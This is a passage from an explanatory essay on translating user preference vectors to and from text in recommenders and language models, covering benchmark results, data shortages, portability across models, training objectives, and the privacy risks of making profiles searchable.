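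The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of named genres that are right with the share of right genres that the model names. The larger language model scored 0.261 when given five films as text, 0.381 with 50 films as vectors and 0.444 with 100 films as vectors. Doddapaneni and colleagues report gains of up to 0.25 over text, but the best vector score here is only 0.18 above the text score. The reported 0.25 matches the gap between 0.444 and the 0.192 scored by a baseline that just counts the most common genres in a person's history.

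A model designed for long texts did better than any of these, scoring 0.557 when given 50 films written out as text. Its input was nearly 16,000 tokens long and it took four times as long to train, so Doddapaneni and colleagues argue that it could be impractical in production. They report no production use of their own method, and they didn't test it on recommending films.

### Too few sincere statements

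Translation lags behind language models' skill at reading, and the most obvious possible explanation is a shortage of suitable data. To learn what weight "I love slow films" implies, an encoder needs data from many people who have both said such things and made choices. Ramos and colleagues knew of no large open dataset of this kind. Persona-Chat, the source of the dialogue test above, has more than 120,000 training examples, but its crowdworkers spoke for assigned characters, so their statements are no evidence of their own choices.

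A shortage of paired data can't fully explain the lag. PRISM pairs people's stated values with their choices, but Chen and colleagues found that those abstract values poorly predicted which text features people rewarded. More such data would help an encoder only if the statements contain the relevant information. Synthetic text can also fill some gaps. For example, CCBR learned to respond to dislikes by training on profiles that a language model wrote.

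Feeds with typed controls may now be collecting the missing pairs, but the data is private. These requests would be awkward training data because many express only what a person wants at the moment. Meta's examples include a live basketball game and a television show the user hasn't caught up on. A fan avoiding spoilers could ask for "fewer posts about this show."

### Text as a cheap rival

Developers have less reason to build an encoder if a few words in a prompt work better. In Spotify's podcast test, a 41-token prompt listing the person's top music artists and basic demographic details raised the hit rate by 10.3%, while the vector raised it by 2.2%. Spotify computes the vector from far more behaviour than such a list can show.

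Adding the vector to the text raised the gain from 10.3% to 13.7%, so the vector contained something the text lacked. This is strong evidence for using both, but only weak evidence for replacing text with vectors. As in most of the prediction tests, the text was a summary of the person's data, so the result doesn't show how well people's own statements would work.

Describing preferences in text doesn't always work best. In tests with simulated users, PReF's weights led to better responses than written instructions did. Ellis and Huang's participants revealed more about their preferences through 13 choices than through their own instructions. *Personalized RewardBench* found that putting raw profiles in the prompt could lower accuracy.

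The best argument for vectors used to be that they require less computation. A language model with a billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications per token, so scoring a million products separately, at ten tokens each, would take about 10¹⁶ multiplications for one person. Scoring them with dot products between vectors of 120 numbers would take 120 million, about 80 million times fewer.

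The podcast model avoids most of that computation because it doesn't score each podcast. Spotify gives each podcast a short code by rounding its embedding to entries in a fixed list, and the model generates the code of the podcast it recommends. Computation therefore no longer grows in proportion to the catalogue. If more recommenders work this way, text will become a practical alternative to vectors even for the first pass over a large catalogue, and developers will have still less reason to build encoders.

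### Vectors tied to one model

Preference vectors are harder to move between models than text is. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that stores a learned prefix for every user, made of L vectors with d numbers each. With L = 10 and d = 4,096, that would be 40,960 numbers per person. The system also trains extra weights inside the language model so that the model responds to these prefixes. If the developer replaces the model, the numbers lose their meaning and the system has to learn them again.

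A written profile, in contrast, can go directly into a new model. In BLUE's tests, a small language model wrote the profiles, and both an embedding model from another company and a language model twelve times as large as the first used them without changes. Tan and colleagues report that on Google reviews, the larger model picked the person's next place correctly 35.1% of the time from the profile, versus 22.1% from the whole history. CLIPR's rules also worked in several models.

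However, refitting doesn't have to involve the user. If the language model changes, Embedding-to-Prefix keeps the 120-number user embeddings and retrains one adapter for everybody. Huber and colleagues expect to retrain the adapter for new user embeddings only if those embeddings shift substantially.

For a linear recommender, there is an even simpler solution when the catalogue stays the same. Suppose the old item embeddings are φ(x) and the new ones φ′(x). The developer can look for the new preference vector θ′ that minimises

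Σₓ (θ′·φ′(x) − θ·φ(x))²,

so that it gives every item nearly the same score as before. In the film example, θ = (1.5, 0.5) gives film A a score of 1.5 and film B a score of 0.5. If the new model represents A as (0, 2) and B as (1, 0), then θ′ = (0.5, 0.75) gives the same scores. This works only if the new embeddings still capture the qualities the person cares about.

Steering vectors have no catalogue of scores to copy. To move UPSHIFT's directions to another chat model, a developer could run the stored conversations through the new model and recompute the differences. The conversations can be reused because they are text. This portability is an advantage of text, but it explains the shortage of good vectors better for chat models than for recommenders, where companies have refitted user embeddings for years.

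### What training and tests reward

The evidence is stronger for the explanation that common training objectives don't reward a model for responding to what the text says. UPR was trained to predict ratings, and changing the favourite genre in someone's profile mostly raised or lowered all the predicted ratings together. Huber and colleagues' tests with random vectors suggest a similar shortcut, since a model can improve its predictions a lot by learning what is true of everyone.

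The training objective isn't the only factor, since every version of TEARS learned from choices and some still barely responded to edits. But changing the objective can be fairly easy once a developer knows what to reward. CCBR's training on dislikes fixed an error that standard data would have left in place. There is therefore more hope of improving translation if the problem is the objective than if people's statements contain too little information.

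A benchmark that tested both encoding and decoding might have revealed such problems earlier. Researchers test encoders by ranking hidden purchases, and decoders by comparing texts or reconstructing activations. Embedding-to-Prefix alone uses four different kinds of score in its four tests, and two of its datasets are private. OpenAI uses yet another measure, preference adherence. Researchers can't tell from these scores whether an encoder that predicts well also produces vectors that somebody could describe.

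But the missing benchmark is probably as much a result of the lag as a cause. Few methods translate both ways, so few teams would have had a method to test on one. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested both directions on the same participants without such a benchmark. Even with PRISM as a common test, several methods for reward models made only small gains over a model with no user vectors.

### The case that the lag is overstated

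Wojtowicz and colleagues' claim that translation methods "remain underdeveloped" is harder to accept for simple topics. Instagram shows everyone who uses the app in English a written list of their topics and lets them correct it. TEARS and CCBR can recommend more crime films or fewer horror films when a person edits their profile. Developers who need only this kind of control over topics don't have to wait for further research.

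The comparison with language models' reading skill is also somewhat unfair. An ordinary sentence doesn't state how large a weight is, so an encoder that can't infer the size hasn't mistranslated the sentence. Where individual deviations from common preferences are as small as Eldagla and colleagues found for chatbot responses, even an ideal encoder would barely improve predictions.

This defence applies less when the sentence does contain the information. Many encoders still place "I don't like horror" near horror, although the language models that could correct them interpret the negation correctly. The defence also doesn't apply to decoding. Nobody outside Instagram can tell whether its list of topics describes what drives the ranking or only names subjects the person has watched, and the company hasn't published a test. A topic list could leave out the features with the largest weights,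 such as a preference for angry posts, and still look right to the person reading it.

### Searching for people in words

Better translation would also make people easier to search for. In Kozaczuk and colleagues' Amazon study, typed queries located people who had recently become parents or moved home. A vector may already contain such facts even if its directions have no names, and a recommender can act on them without anyone knowing. Naming the directions lets an employee, an advertiser with access or a thief search for "new parents" and get a list of them.

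The list would also contain many errors, which would do harm of their own. If 5% of users are new parents and a search makes them five times as common among the top results, only a quarter of those results are new parents. The others might include someone who bought a gift, or someone who lost a pregnancy after buying baby clothes.

Preference statements can be revealing even before a system encodes them. Dear Algo requests on Threads are public posts, and PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta didn't specify whether the requests contribute to long-term profiles or advertising. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if a user shares it.

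Names can also help to protect people, because a company can only remove a direction deliberately once it has found it. If v is a direction of length 1 for "new parent", the vector without it is

θ′ = θ − (θ·v)v.

Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for baby products and the second for shopping at five in the morning, and a person has θ = (2, 1). Removing the component along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which has no weight on baby products. But if new parents are unusually likely to shop at five in the morning, the remaining entry is still some evidence that the person is a new parent. A company would have to train a new classifier on the edited vectors to check how much of the trait is left. It would also have to repeat the removal whenever it recomputes the vector, because the purchases are still in the person's history.

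A fact stored as text may also have to be deleted from several places. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, and to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references but leaves the original source in place.

Keeping each person's data in a separate vector makes deletion simpler. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) proposes training an independent prefix for each user, so that a company can delete one without affecting the others. Embedding-to-Prefix doesn't allow this, because it trains one adapter on everybody's data. Neither does a recommender that fits its film vectors to all its users' ratings. Deleting a user's row removes their preference vector, but their ratings have already helped shape the film vectors used for everyone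 else.
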